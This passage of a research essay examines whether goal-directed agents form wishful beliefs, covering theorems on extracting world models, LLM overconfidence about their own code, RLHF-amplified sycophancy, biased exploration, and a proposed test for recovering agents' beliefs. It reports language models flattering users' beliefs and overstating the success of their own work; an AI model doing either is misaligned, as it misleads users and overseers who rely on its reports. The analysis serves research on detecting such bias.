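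Agents that learn by imitating past successes can make a related mistake, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every past run that got 5 used the second action, so an agent asked to get 5 will choose it, although its average reward is only 0.5. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between what counts as success in training and the objective used to judge the agent. When the two match, imitating successes improves the policy, though sometimes too cautiously.

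### How the bias could survive many goals

The theorems on goals limit wishful beliefs only where their assumptions hold, and training can depart from those assumptions in several ways.

Varied training goals may still all favour the same outcome. Suppose every errand ends at a charger, so a taken charger never helps the robot complete one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the agent is competent both at goals that require an event to happen "at most *r* times" and at goals that require it to happen "more than *r* times". Ordinary training goals may include only one of these kinds. Even then, a second charger with a known chance of being free could penalise a bias towards believing the first is free, if that chance fell in the right range.

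Completing the task is one motive that nearly all training goals share. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had language models estimate whether finished solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. A separate run of the model that had written the code made each estimate:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
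| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

It is less clear that a motive caused this optimism. The GPT model rated its own code more highly than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code more highly than its own. The estimates were too high for every pairing of judge and code-writing model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the judge becomes overconfident because the code looks plausible. Asking the judge to look for bugs lowered the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

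Human approval is another motive that many tasks share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds that training a language model on human preferences makes it endorse the user's belief more often if answers that do so earn a higher average reward than other answers. This result is about what the model says, and the model's own estimates may not change.

Goals may also be correlated with the environments in which they appear. Suppose the ferry runs on time with a chance of 0.8 on calm days and 0.4 on stormy days, which are equally common. The robot can't sense the weather, but during training it delivers parcels only on calm days and cleans only on stormy ones, so its goal is good evidence about the weather. It does well to expect a chance of 0.8 when it has a parcel and 0.4 when it has to clean. If the council then starts assigning errands regardless of the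 weather, the true chance is 0.6 for both, and the robot's learned estimates are exactly the wishful beliefs of the earlier example. The theorem doesn't cover this robot's training, because the theorem assumes competence at every goal in one environment with fixed probabilities.

The theorem's error bound does little to constrain beliefs about rare events, such as a ferry sinking once in 1,000 crossings. Even for a perfect robot and a depth of 201, the bound for that ferry is about 0.003, three times the true probability. A cargo robot that gives sinking a probability of zero and a salvage robot that gives it a probability of 4 in 1,000 would both be within the bound. Varied alternatives are unlikely to help much, since few would have a probability between those two estimates.

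An agent's goal also affects which data it collects. Suppose a robot wants the ferry to be on time. It checks once, stops if the ferry is on time, and otherwise checks one more time. If the true chance of the ferry being on time is 0.6, the share of on-time ferries in the robot's records will average 0.72. For a robot that wants the ferry to be late, and checks a second time only if the first ferry is on time, the share will average 0.48. Both robots record what they see correctly, but their estimates will be wishful on average if they treat these shares as the true chance.

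Goal-directed exploration can just as easily make a model too pessimistic. If the ferry is late on its first few crossings, the robot may switch to a road with a 0.5 chance of success and never learn that the ferry's chance is 0.6. If its estimate for the ferry had been too high instead, it would have taken the ferry more often and corrected the error. *Optimistic World Models* describes this as a known problem in control theory, where a model can become accurate about the actions an agent keeps taking but stay wrong about the others. The classical remedy biases the model towards high reward and slowly reduces that bias to zero, so that the agent keeps trying neglected options long enough to learn about them.

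The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that an agent has low regret, but makes no assumption about how it gathers data. An agent that has stopped exploring may not have low regret, with no sign of this in its own experience. The robot that stays on the road has a regret of about 0.17. Richens and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem because their agents learned from random behaviour.

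Finally, a cautious decision rule may offset an optimistic belief. Suppose the robot internally estimates 0.8 for the ferry but multiplies this by three quarters before comparing the ferry with the carrier. It then makes the right choice with every carrier. This case violates none of the theorem's assumptions, which concern only the robot's choices.

*Mismatched No More* uses an offset of this kind. In the earlier bridge example, the optimistic model raises the chance that the bridge is down from 0.8 to 0.952. The method's adjusted reward in effect multiplies each return by the true probability divided by the modelled one, which gives 10 × 0.8/0.952 if the bridge is down and 2 × 0.2/0.048 if it is up. Both are about 8.4, the true average return. The offset stops working if someone reuses only part of the system, for example by giving the model to a different planner. The researchers dropped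 the adjustment in their robot experiments because it discouraged exploration.

### A possible test

To look for wishful beliefs directly, an observer must recover what the agent believes, which may differ from what is true. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem for this case. It assumes that the agent would perform well if its own model were correct, rather than that it performs well in the real environment. The same extraction procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same error bound.

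The observer still has to know the agent's goals, as in the earlier gamble. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem.

The variant also assumes that the agent has one model for all its goals, but a wishful agent may not. An observer could therefore divide the goals into a set that favours an event and a set that disfavours it, and recover a model from each. Suppose a ferry lands at the east quay with probability 0.6. As in the original method, the robot turns left to bet on at most *r* east landings in ten crossings, or right to bet on more than *r*. Whichever way it turns, goals in the first set also require the robot to land at the east quay on an eleventh crossing, while goals in the second set require it to miss that quay.

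The extra crossing reduces the chance of success by the same factor for both options, so it shouldn't affect the first turn. In both sets, an unbiased robot switches from right to left when *r* reaches 6. A robot that believes its chance of landing there is 0.8 when it needs to land there and 0.4 when it needs to miss would switch at 8 in the first set and 4 in the second.

This test would miss a robot that is wishful only about the eleventh crossing. The observer could check by asking the robot to choose between relying on that crossing and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and repeating the choice at many different odds. If the resulting probabilities for landing and missing added up to more than one, that would suggest a wishful belief. But Cho and Koshiyama found that language models overstate the chances of both outcomes even in stories about other people, so the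 observer would also need to test the robot on events it has no reason to want or avoid.

A cautious decision rule could still hide the bias. A robot that believes the ferry's chance is 0.8 but acts as if it were 0.6 may choose a ticket with a chance just above 0.6, which is almost a quarter worse than the ferry by the robot's own model. The variant covers this robot only if the allowed regret is about 0.25, and with that much allowed, an observer can't tell from these choices whether the robot believes 0.6 or 0.8.

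No published experiment appears to make this comparison. The closest is probably Letcher and colleagues' MountainCar comparison of position and velocity goals, but neither set of goals favoured a chance event that the other disfavoured.

Their extraction method, P-learning, could be adapted for agents whose values an observer can read. But if a set of goals is too small to determine the model, the simplest version of P-learning returns the solution closest to its starting guess. Two extractions that start from the same guess might then agree even if the agent's beliefs change with its goals. An observer could guard against this by repeating each extraction from several starting guesses and comparing only the probabilities that stay the same across them.
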